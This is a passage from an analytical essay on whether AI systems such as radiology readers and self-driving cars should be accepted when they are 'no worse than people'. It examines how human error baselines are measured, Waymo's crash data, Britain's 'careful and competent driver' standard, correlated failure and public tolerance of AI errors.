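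Most researchers instead test readers on a separate set of films with extra difficult or diseased cases, because an ordinary sample would contain too few of these to measure performance. The British breast screening programme tests its staff this way, using sets of 60 challenging examinations. According to *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, researchers gave two of these sets to a commercial AI and compared its results with those of 552 human readers, 68% of the programme's total. The readers averaged 90% sensitivity and 76% specificity, and the AI reached 91% and 77%.

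The comparison is fair on those 120 examinations, but the readers' 10% miss rate and 24% false-alarm rate are not reliable estimates of their rates in daily practice. Cancer was present in 29% of the breasts in the test, whereas fewer than one woman in a hundred has it at an ordinary screening. The test cases were also harder than usual, which raises the error rate. But people miss less when they expect to find something. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The two effects work in opposite directions, and no simple correction turns a result from an enriched set into a rate for the clinic. An AI unaffected by how common the disease is would have an advantage over human readers in the clinic that the test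 doesn't show.

### Human reliability analysis

Some tasks happen too rarely to measure their failure rate by counting. A reactor operator, for example, may face a particular alarm only once in a career. Engineers in the nuclear industry therefore developed human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability of an error from the type of task and the conditions in which people do it.

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and colleagues developed for American nuclear regulators. According to training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, an analyst works through these steps:

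1. Split the task into small steps.
2. Look up a nominal error probability for each step in the THERP handbook.
3. Multiply it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10, according to stress, the type of task and the worker's experience.
4. Adjust it for dependence, meaning that one person's failure can make another's more likely.
5. Calculate the probability of each route to failure and add these up.

The Energy Institute's *Human reliability analysis* (2011), a briefing note from a British professional body, gives a nominal probability of 0.003 for choosing the wrong control from a row of similar ones identified only by labels. If stress calls for a multiplier of 5, the probability rises to 0.015. Suppose a colleague checks the choice and, judging independently, would miss an error 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, a wrong choice gets through with a probability of 0.015 × 0.05 = 0.00075. But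 they may not be independent, because the colleague hears the same alarm and may trust the first worker. THERP's rule for "moderate" dependence raises the checker's failure probability from 0.05 to (1 + 6 × 0.05)/7 = 0.19, and the combined probability to about 0.0028, nearly four times as high. The same reasoning applies to a second radiologist who can see the first one's report.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker. J. C. Williams proposed it in 1985. The analyst assigns the whole task to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability, and then chooses from 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier. For each condition, the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies:

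error probability = nominal probability × [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1] × …

with one bracket for every condition.

The Energy Institute gives the example of a crane that lifts containers over a production area, where a dropped load could release flammable gas. The nominal probability of an error is 0.003 per lift. Extreme time pressure can multiply this by up to 11, but the analysts judged the pressure to be less than extreme and chose a multiplier of 6, which applies half the maximum increase ((11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6). The estimate is therefore 0.003 × 6 = 0.018, or 18 errors in 1,000 lifts, and the team concluded that the work had to change. Several conditions together have a much larger effect. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) gives an example in which inexperience, an unfamiliar technique and a misjudged risk raise the same 0.003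 to 0.11.

The proportions are matters of opinion. An analyst who put the crane team's time pressure at 0.2 of the maximum would get 9 errors per 1,000 lifts, and one who put it at 0.8 would get 27. Bell and Holroyd list this subjectivity among HEART's weaknesses and warn that two assessors can reach very different figures for the same task. The method has some empirical support. Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 practitioners estimate the error probabilities of 30 tasks whose true values the researchers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method, JHEDI. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method was clearly better than the others. The researchers thought that people could apply all three more consistently.

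For X-rays, the hospital group should count errors instead. HEART's nominal error probability for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill is 0.16. An analyst who put film reading in that class would start from 160 errors per 1,000 films, more than ten times the group's own figure. Reliability analysis is more useful for estimating how much a known error rate might rise at night or under pressure.

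### How the definition of an error changes the rate

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) gives two figures for human error in reading X-rays. The 3–6% rate for general radiography comes from a 1999 comparison of experienced observers who interpreted emergency X-rays. The 10–14% rate for knee osteoarthritis comes from a controlled study that compared readers' yes-or-no judgements with those of experts. Topff and colleagues cite two more results. In one, radiologists disagreed with each other in 1–3% of cases when the mix of normal and abnormal films resembled daily practice. In the other, Hwang and colleagues used AI to search 4,208 chest X-rays reported as normal and found relevant missed abnormalities on 2.4% of them.

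| Source of the rate | Films | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topff and colleagues | Routine chest X-rays, with review only where AI and report differed | Unreported finding that could affect the outcome | 0.2% (0.1% confirmed) |
| Peer review | Everyday mixture | Disagreement between radiologists | 1–3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Chest X-rays reported as normal, searched with AI | Relevant missed abnormality | 2.4% |
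| General radiography | Emergency X-rays | Error by an experienced observer | 3–6% |
| Knee osteoarthritis | Controlled research set | Different judgement from the experts' | 10–14% |
| Kaviani and colleagues | Chest X-rays reported as normal, all reread | Any of nine findings left out of the report | 14.2% |

Only three of these rates are close to the one the hospital group needs, the number of misses per 1,000 chest X-rays reported as normal. Kaviani and colleagues found 142, and Hwang and colleagues found 24. Radiologists in the Dutch study reported 16,414 films as normal, so their rate would be 2.1 even if all 35 confirmed misses were among those films. An AI that misses 10 per 1,000 would look 14 times better than the radiologists in Kaviani and colleagues' study, but nearly five times worse than those in the Dutch study.

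Differences between the patients are unlikely to explain much of this. Patients in the Dutch study were older, averaging 61 years against 39 in the study by Kaviani and colleagues, and radiologists usually have more disease to miss in older patients. The Dutch researchers attribute their low rate mainly to including abnormal reports as well as normal ones and to defining clinical relevance more strictly. Their partial rereading must also have contributed.

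The Danish results also vary with the definition. Hospital reports identified 87.2% of remarkable films in the 2024 study, but 72.3% of abnormal films in an earlier study by Plesner and colleagues, which Topff and colleagues cite. "Abnormal" is the wider category, so it includes more findings that radiologists might leave out of a report, sometimes deliberately.

### When the experts disagree

Counting errors requires knowing the right answer, which researchers call the ground truth. A biopsy may provide it for a missed cancer, but for most X-rays it comes from other radiologists, who also make mistakes.

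In *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gives the example of inspectors who look for scratches on phones. If a second inspector disagrees with the first on one phone in ten, and the first inspector's labels are treated as the truth, "human-level performance" is 90%. The inspectors might all ignore scratches under 1 mm and report those over 3 mm, but disagree about those in between. Once they agree to report every scratch above 1.5 mm, their measured performance rises, even though they are no better at seeing scratches. Ng advises making the labels consistent before trying to outperform people.

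Suppose two radiologists each misjudge 5% of films in a yes-or-no task, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of films. A study that treats one radiologist's readings as the truth will therefore report a 9.5% error rate for the other, almost double the real one. The study can also understate the error rate if both radiologists tend to overlook the same things, such as nodules behind the heart, because it records no error when they are both wrong.

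In the Dutch study, the hospitals' radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 misses that the vendor's radiologist had identified. They judged that seven findings were not clearly present, three were already known and unchanged, and two didn't matter clinically. The radiologists therefore disagreed about whether about a quarter of the apparent errors were errors at all. Knee osteoarthritis poses a more basic problem, because specialists still debate whether the criteria for reading the X-rays match the patient's actual condition. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether anyone can deduce an error rate from such criteria. Their own AI disagreed with the experts in 13% of cases, which is within the range for human readers. The AI may have been as inaccurate as those readers, or many of the knees may simply have been borderline.

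Later events can show whether some readings were correct. In the Dutch study, a CT scan confirmed one of the missed nodules, which proved to be a metastasis of ovarian cancer. But doctors mostly order scans for patients whose X-rays look suspicious, so an audit that counts only confirmed cases leaves out patients whom nobody investigated. For unconfirmed cases, the best a hospital can do is use several independent readers and publish how often they disagreed. If the experts differ on 5% of films, a gap of half a percentage point between the AI and the radiologists may come entirely from the choice of experts.

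### Choosing whom to compare with

Even a perfect measurement leaves open whose errors to measure. The clearest example is the comparison between trainees and specialists in Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which pooled 83 studies of generative AI in diagnosis. The models were right in 52.1% of cases on average. Seventeen of the studies also tested physicians, whom the researchers classed as non-experts if they were trainees or residents and as experts if they were further on in their careers:

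| Comparator | Physicians' lead in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All physicians | 9.9 | −2.3 to 22.0 |
| Non-experts | 0.6 | −14.5 to 15.7 |
| Experts | 15.8 | 4.4 to 27.1 |

The same models therefore matched physicians or fell well short of them, depending on which physicians they were compared with. Even the comparison with non-experts doesn't show that the two performed equally, because the interval is so wide that the trainees could have been 15 points better than the AI or 14 points worse. Takita and colleagues judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small and nobody outside the AI companies knew whether the models had seen the cases in training. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* (2025) adds that most of the studies did not report their prompts in a standard way.

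The results are also old, because the review covers studies published only up to June 2024. Of these, 54 tested GPT-4 and 40 tested GPT-3.5, which several newer generations of models have since replaced. A hospital can't use the review to judge how a model available in late 2026 compares with its doctors. The 52.1% figure also doesn't measure accuracy in everyday practice, since many of the studies used published case reports or deliberately difficult cases.

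Physicians' working conditions also matter when measuring how often they fail. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* contrasts the review with a randomised trial by Tu and colleagues, in which an AI called AMIE outperformed 20 primary care physicians in simulated text consultations. Most physicians examine patients and talk to them face to face, so a text trial removes part of what they normally rely on. This baseline is fair for a text-based advice service but could understate how well the same physicians do in person.

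Tiredness and interruptions also change the baseline. To update HEART's multipliers, Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, screened about 25,000 papers, abstracts and other sources, of which only 180 met their standard of evidence. They estimate that errors are about 2.4 times as likely at three in the morning as at four in the afternoon, that interruptions make them two to four times as likely, and that high emotional stress roughly doubles them. These factors come from many kinds of work and may not hold for radiology. If the time-of-day factor did, and the hospital group had measured its 15 misses per 1,000 in mid-afternoon, the same radiologists would miss 36 per 1,000 at three in the morning. A provider could make its AI look good by comparing it with the night shift. For an AI that will work around the clock, the fair baseline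 is the average over all shifts, weighted by the number of films in each.

An AI should be compared with the whole service it would replace, including any second reading and any later check by the referring doctor. The press release on mammography reports that having two people read each mammogram raises cancer detection by 6–15%. If one reader finds 80 of 100 cancers on average, two would find about 85 to 92. An AI that finds 80 matches the average reader, but a hospital that replaced both readers with it would miss about 5 to 12 more cancers.

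Some places have no existing service for an AI to replace. If a region has no radiologist to read its films, every disease visible on them goes undetected until it causes symptoms, and an AI that catches 80% could do a lot of good even if specialists elsewhere catch 95%. Lenskjold and colleagues raise a milder version of this argument when they ask whether somewhat lower accuracy would be worth accepting to relieve overworked departments. The argument depends on the shortage being real. A hospital that could hire radiologists but prefers not to can't use having no radiologists as its baseline, and one that compares its AI with no service today should repeat the comparison once staff become available.

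### What to report about a baseline

AI developers face the same problem when they compare a model with human experts, and some have begun to agree on what to disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to report how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. Developers should also report what resources these people could use, how they scored, and how their test differed from the AI's. Under the standard, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of reference.

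*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' spring 2025 reports with the standard and found that the developers included many of the details inconsistently and omitted a few. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a broader reporting template, under which testers define a correct answer, explain why the ground truth is valid, and pilot the test and calibrate its baselines before running it. A hospital can ask a provider for the same information, although none of this is specific to medicine.

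### Checklist for a claimed human baseline

A deployer that is offered a figure for human error can put these questions to whoever produced it:

1. What counted as an error, and did the same graders apply the same written definition and severity classes to the people and the AI?
2. What is the denominator: all cases, diseased cases, or cases reported as normal?
3. How did anyone discover the errors? Incident reports, and audits that reread only flagged cases, give a minimum.
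4. Did the cases come from ordinary work? If the testers added difficult or diseased ones, the rates apply only to that test set.
5. Who decided the right answers, did they work independently of the people under test, and how often did they disagree with each other?
6. How many people took part, how experienced were they, and who chose them?
7. Did they have their usual time, patient information, equipment and colleagues, and did the test include nights and busy shifts?
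8. Does the figure describe one reader or the whole service, with its second readings and later checks?
9. Is this the care that patients would really receive without the AI?
10. How many errors does the rate rest on, and how wide is its confidence interval?
11. Who paid for the measurement, and would they gain from a high human error rate?

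## Whether "no worse than people" is a sound criterion

The parity rule lets an organisation use an AI system if it does no worse than people. The result depends on how the organisation defines "worse". The hypothetical hospital group's AI passes if the group counts every miss equally, but fails if it weights misses by severity. The version of the rule worth defending therefore compares residual risk.

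### The case for parity

When a hospital rejects an AI that reads scans, radiologists read them instead, and they also miss things. Anyone who rejects a system because it makes mistakes therefore has to count the mistakes people will make in its place, including those they make while waiting for a better system.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, quantified this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths under a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and under policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They repeated the calculation for many combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve. In the short term, the early policy saved more lives under nearly all combinations, and hundreds of thousands more under some. In the long term, it saved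 more lives under every combination, in some cases more than half a million.

Most of those lives would be saved in later years. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) gives an estimate of 36,640 US road deaths in 2025. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer, they would prevent 1% of these deaths, or about 370 a year. The larger numbers depend on the cars becoming common and much safer. Kalra and Groves expect early release to speed this up because developers learn from miles on real roads.

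This part of the argument is weaker for the hospital group. As Lenskjold and colleagues point out, approved medical AI is usually "locked", so it gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. The provider could use the hospital's films to build a better version, but only if somebody found the misses. Under the group's plan, nobody rereads the films the AI reports as normal.

Kalra and Groves set their lower threshold at 10% better than people. Replacing people with an AI that performs only as well as they do saves no lives at first, so the case for doing it depends on later improvement or some other benefit, such as freeing radiologists' time.

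Early release can also backfire. *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* (O'Malley, 2026) describes the reaction when a self-driving Waymo taxi collided with a motorbike in south London in June 2026. Many people online took a photograph of the crash as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. One crash is very weak evidence about a crash rate, but if enough people reacted this way, a government might ban the cars and lose their later benefits.

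Supporters of parity add that the rule is measurable and familiar to courts. It is measurable up to a point, but published miss rates for radiologists differ by a factor of about 70. Under English law, driving is careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and courts judge doctors by what a responsible body of doctors would have done. But these tests apply to each act. A driver with thirty clean years is still liable for running a red light, and a hospital could not answer a patient's claim by showing that its AI misses fewer tumours than radiologists do on average.

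### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Driving is the best test of the "no worse than people" rule, because regulators have had to decide which drivers to use as the standard and at least one company's cars have driven enough miles to compare with human drivers. While preparing Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, two law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, consulted on three possible standards. A self-driving car would have to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver. According to the British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who replied wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. In 2022 the Law Commissions recommended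 that ministers set the standard.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without them. In June 2026 the government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft sets the minimum safety standard at the level of careful and competent drivers.

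Requiring a self-driving car to match a careful driver is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose such drivers cover a tenth of all miles and crash five times as often per mile as careful ones. If careful drivers crash once per million miles, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 crashes per million miles. A car that crashes 1.2 times per million miles is safer than the average driver but crashes 20% more often than a careful one.

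The government considered setting a higher standard than the competent and careful driver but decided against it. Nobody had defined a higher standard, and one would go beyond the planned United Nations regulation on automated driving, which also uses the competent and careful driver. The government also expected the extra requirements to delay vehicles that could save lives. Kalra and Groves make the same argument.

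Some people asked for a numerical safety standard for self-driving vehicles, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a record matching the safest few per cent of drivers. The government gave several reasons for refusing. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically meaningful results soon. Risk varies between types of road, official statistics don't include every collision, and some police forces have had trouble recording them. Collision figures also become available too late, because ministers must authorise a vehicle before it has a record. Ministers will report on the fleet's performance every year, but they will assess it against the Act's two general aims rather than a numerical standard.

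The draft instead relies on behaviour, expecting a vehicle to keep control, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, interact safely with other road users and adapt to the road and weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar standard, under which a vehicle would have to drive well enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. The British government assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. That assumption works for people, because a learner who copes with roundabouts and pedestrian crossings will almost certainly recognise a parked fire engine, but somebody has to check whether software will too.

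The draft requires anyone who uses data on human drivers as evidence to draw it from comparable places and circumstances. The data must also sufficiently represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a summary by the law firm CMS. ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government appears not to have responded yet. It plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to its announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

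### Waymo's record against the average driver

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Average human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
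| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

In whole numbers, Waymo had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and includes them whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the types of road its taxis use, excluding motorways. It weights this human data towards the areas where its taxis drive most. Because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human rate for those crashes. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

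The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own study in July 2026. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results for individual cities, which come from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), look odd beside Waymo's:

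| Reduction in crashes | Phoenix | Los Angeles | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis (crashes with any injury) | 71% | 65% | 90% |
| IIHS study | 76% | 71% | 35% |

Of these three cities, San Francisco is where Waymo does best in its own analysis and worst in the IIHS study. The two cover different miles and probably count different crashes, so they don't contradict each other. But Waymo's injury-crash rate hardly differs between San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), while its estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The 90% reduction in San Francisco therefore depends heavily on a high estimate of how often people crash on those streets. The estimate may well be right, but outsiders will find it hard to check. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains more generally that crash data for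 self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than those for human drivers.

Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver, so it doesn't test the British standard directly. But even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average, Waymo's rate would still be nearly two-thirds lower than theirs. Waymo therefore appears to meet both versions of the parity rule on the American city streets where it operates.

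That doesn't show how its cars would do on a single-track road in Norfolk. techUK, a British technology trade association, goes further, arguing that direct comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be "largely ineffective" until self-driving cars are as widespread as other cars. This seems too pessimistic where both kinds of car use the same streets, but it is a fair warning against applying the 82% figure to other roads.

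### Averages and the people behind them

An average can improve while some people become worse off. Suppose a tenth of the hospital group's 20,000 films a year come from patients who have had lung surgery, and that the AI misses something on 40 per 1,000 of these films while radiologists miss something on 20. The AI's overall rate can still be 10 per 1,000, compared with 15 for radiologists. Switching to the AI would then cut total misses from 300 a year to 200, but double the misses among patients who have had lung surgery from 40 to 80.

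Defenders of parity reply that almost any change to a service makes somebody worse off, and that refusing the AI would mean 100 more misses a year overall. But the hospital could send the 2,000 films from these patients to radiologists and leave the rest to the AI. The total would then fall to 120 + 40 = 160 misses a year, and no group would be worse off than before.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related argument by Koopman and Widen, that the safety of automated vehicles involves more than net harm. The British draft partly reflects this view, since it requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Waymo's figures are reassuring on this point. Compared with average human drivers, its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and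 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

This objection is a reason to amend the parity rule rather than abandon it. The system has to be no worse than people for each group that might plausibly fare badly, as well as on average. The hospital should name those groups before the test, because if it compares enough groups afterwards, some will look worse by chance.

### Errors that no competent person would make

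American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles because the vehicles could drive past such buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo reported no injuries, so these cases do not affect its injury figures. A human driver caught passing 19 school buses would probably have lost their licence, however few crashes they had caused.

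Defenders of parity can answer that only the harm matters. A family gains nothing from knowing that the driver who hit their child made an understandable mistake. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate an AI that makes as many mistakes as humans but different ones. If the mistakes are equally harmful, there seems to be little reason not to tolerate them.

Unfamiliar mistakes often do more harm than familiar ones because people take precautions against the mistakes they expect, and safeguards developed around human error can miss other kinds. Children learn that traffic stops for the school bus, so they may not watch for a car that fails to stop. A doctor who receives a "normal" report may still wonder about a faint nodule, but won't suspect that the scan's reader overlooked a fist-sized mass.

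Given this objection, the hospital should compare the harm that remains after others have had a chance to catch the mistakes, and it should test the AI on things nobody would bother to ask a radiologist. An examiner can learn a good deal about a person from a short driving test because human abilities tend to occur together, but Waymo's cars could cross San Francisco safely and still fail to stop for a bus.

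### Correlated failure

Every Waymo car with the same software had the same problem with school buses. In a correlated failure like this, one fault makes every copy of a system fail on the same kind of case. People share weaknesses too, but each driver or doctor also has their own habits and bad days.

If 100 clinicians together read 1,000 diseased films a day, and each independently misses 10% of the films they read, they miss 100 a day on average. A single AI model reading the same number might miss 96 on 99 days out of 100, but miss 500 on the remaining day because of a fault, perhaps caused by new scanner settings.

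| Diseased films missed | 100 clinicians | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average day | 100 | 100 |
| Typical day | about 100 | 96 |
| Worst day in 100 | about 122 | 500 |

The averages are almost equal because (99 × 96 + 500)/100 is almost exactly 100. The clinicians' total varies little. Even if one clinician missed all ten of their diseased films while the other 99 performed as usual, the total would rise by only nine. The model reads all the films, so no other reader's results dilute its mistakes.

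A trial could easily fail to detect this. If the bad days come at random, a ten-day trial has a 90% chance of including none (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and it would probably show the model missing slightly less than the clinicians.

Misses are harder to correct when they are concentrated, even if the total is the same, because a hospital that can recall and re-examine 20 patients a day can't do it for 500. A second reading by the same model wouldn't help, because it would repeat the mistake, whereas a second clinician might catch what the first one missed.

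Correlated errors also have an advantage. Once somebody finds the fault, the hospital can correct every copy of the model and rerun that day's films. It has no comparable way to find and correct the scattered errors of 100 clinicians. This only helps if somebody notices the fault, and a missed tumour may stay hidden for months. A single correction doesn't always work either. The Austin school district reported more violations after Waymo's first repair.

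Clinicians' errors aren't fully independent, because clinicians may have learnt from the same textbook, follow the same mistaken guideline or all be tired during the same flu season. These shared causes narrow the gap in the example but don't remove it.

Requiring an AI system to do no worse than people on average is not enough when its failures are correlated, because two systems with the same average error rate can carry very different risks. A hospital using AI to read films also needs a limit on how many patients one fault could affect before somebody stops it. It can meet that limit by having radiologists or a different model check a sample of films each day.

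### What people tolerate

Many people want AI to do better than humans, but the evidence for this is less consistent than it first appears. In February 2022, Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff at a Danish radiology department what error rates they would accept from humans and AI reporting on knee osteoarthritis. The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries and administrators, accepted average error rates of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The department's own AI had an error rate of 13% in an earlier test, so it met neither standard. The researchers had excluded one person who would accept 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that answer would change the averages to about 11.7% and 8.4%, leaving a smaller but still clear gap.

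A much larger German survey found no consistent difference between the error rates people accept from algorithms and from human experts. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people about predictions of loan default, reoffending, suitability for a job and healthy behaviour. Respondents thought that algorithms got about 20% to 30% of cases wrong, but would accept only 5% to 7%. On every topic except loan default, half the respondents answered about algorithms and half about human experts. People over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from humans, while younger people accepted about four more from algorithms.

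Study design may explain part of the difference. The Danish staff answered both questions one after the other, which encouraged them to compare humans with AI, while most German respondents saw only one version. The German answers suggest that people may want few errors from anyone, and that some of the stricter demand on AI appears only when people consider humans and AI together.

*Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 women at a Swedish hospital that was testing AI in breast screening. The women were much readier to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from an AI. Most said that humans err, but technology in healthcare should work. Two gave a different reason, having reached the argument about correlated failure on their own. They argued that a radiologist who misses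 a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic.

Most of the 84 people who attended six workshops in Britain found the average driver unacceptable as a standard for self-driving cars, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). Support for a "careful and competent" standard rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards, it seems largely because the organisers had explained that it was well above average. Participants still disagreed about what it meant. Some placed it among the top 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers reached it. A survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* suggests that many people want self-driving vehicles to be safer than a competent and careful driver. While 36.8%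 of respondents would use a vehicle as safe as such a driver, 56.5% would use one that was slightly safer, and about three in four would use one that was much safer.

Some of this is probably bias. Rafe and Das cite research by Shariff and colleagues in which people were more outraged by harm from a machine than by the same harm from a person, and preferred a human to be in control even when the outcomes were identical. Such preferences can hurt patients. If the Danish department applied its two limits strictly, it would reject an AI with a 9% error rate and keep human readers with an 11.3% rate, resulting in 23 more errors per 1,000 patients.

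But people can also have good reasons to reject an AI that only matches the average person. Rafe and Das mention a finding by Nees that most people rate their own driving as above average. Most drivers can in fact be safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate. In the earlier example with drunk and distracted drivers, careful drivers cover nine-tenths of the miles and crash once per million miles, while the average is 1.4 crashes. A careful driver who switched to a self-driving car with the average crash rate would face 40% more crashes.

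Uncertainty is another good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard. A hospital has years of experience with its radiologists and perhaps a few months of tests with an AI, so the AI's true error rate could be well above the measured one. Participants in the British workshops recognised that they would want stronger proof before self-driving cars arrived than once the cars were familiar. If the stricter demand were pure prejudice, experience would have less effect on it. The Danish and German surveys did not separate the possible reasons, as they could have done by, for example, telling people that an AI's errors were independent and its error rate well established.

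The hospital group could therefore reasonably require its AI to beat the radiologists by some margin at first, and reduce the margin as evidence accumulates. A permanent margin would be harder to justify, because even after the uncertainty had gone, it would deny patients an AI that beat the radiologists by less than the margin.

### Blame and redress

Several of the Swedish women held the radiologist responsible for the final result, whatever the AI did. The hospital group's plan removes the radiologist for every film that the AI reports as normal. A patient with a missed tumour might then have to establish whether the provider, the hospital or the person who configured the scanner was at fault. Even if fewer patients were harmed, those who were could find it harder to get an explanation or compensation.

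Britain has dealt with much of this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A 2024 Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and provides for sanctions and independent investigations. A hospital group could copy part of this by accepting liability for the AI's reports as if its own radiologists had written them.

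This objection adds a condition that the hospital must meet before using the AI, whatever its failure rate, and leaves the acceptable rate unchanged. The condition also affects safety, because an organisation that pays for its system's mistakes has a reason to reduce them.

### More films and more miles

An AI that reads films cheaply may lead doctors to order more of them. If the number of films reported as normal doubled from 20,000 to 40,000 a year, the AI would miss something on 400 of them, compared with the radiologists' 300, even though its miss rate would be a third lower.

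That isn't necessarily a bad result. The extra patients would otherwise have had no X-ray, and the AI would find disease in some of them. If it misses disease in a patient, they are in roughly the same position as without the X-ray, unless a false "normal" result leads them to ignore their symptoms. The fair comparison is with what would have happened to these patients without an X-ray, and it should include the harm from unnecessary tests.

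Extra driving is harder to excuse because it endangers people who get nothing from the trip. If cheap robotaxis replace walking and bus journeys, pedestrians face more cars. If robotaxis injure people at the same rate per mile as human drivers, any increase in miles means more injuries. With Waymo's figures, total driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their previous number (3.77/0.67 ≈ 5.6). A deployer that expects much more use should therefore compare total harm as well as rates, and require a failure rate far enough below the human one to offset the growth.

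### When people do the task badly

An AI system that is no worse than people may still have a terrible error rate. Road crashes kill about 1.19 million people a year worldwide, according to Rafe and Das. The British government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035, so it doesn't regard the current human rate as acceptable. Self-driving cars that only matched the average driver would contribute nothing towards that target.

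The problem is worse where people can barely do the task. Rebitschek and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Given one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, it rates the reoffender as the higher risk about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They also cite meta-analyses in which algorithms did no better than experts at prediction. If judges are no more accurate than COMPAS, then COMPAS meets the "no worse than people" criterion. But matching judges can't justify keeping someone in prison on such weak evidence. It may equally be a reason to stop judges from relying on their own predictions.

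An AI that is no worse than people may also be worse than other available options. Viberg Johansson and colleagues describe a trial of 55,581 women at the same Swedish hospital, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. The AI and one radiologist found more cancers than two radiologists did, and recalled fewer women for further tests. An AI working alone might match two unaided radiologists and still do worse than this combination, so a hospital would be wrong to compare it only with the radiologists.

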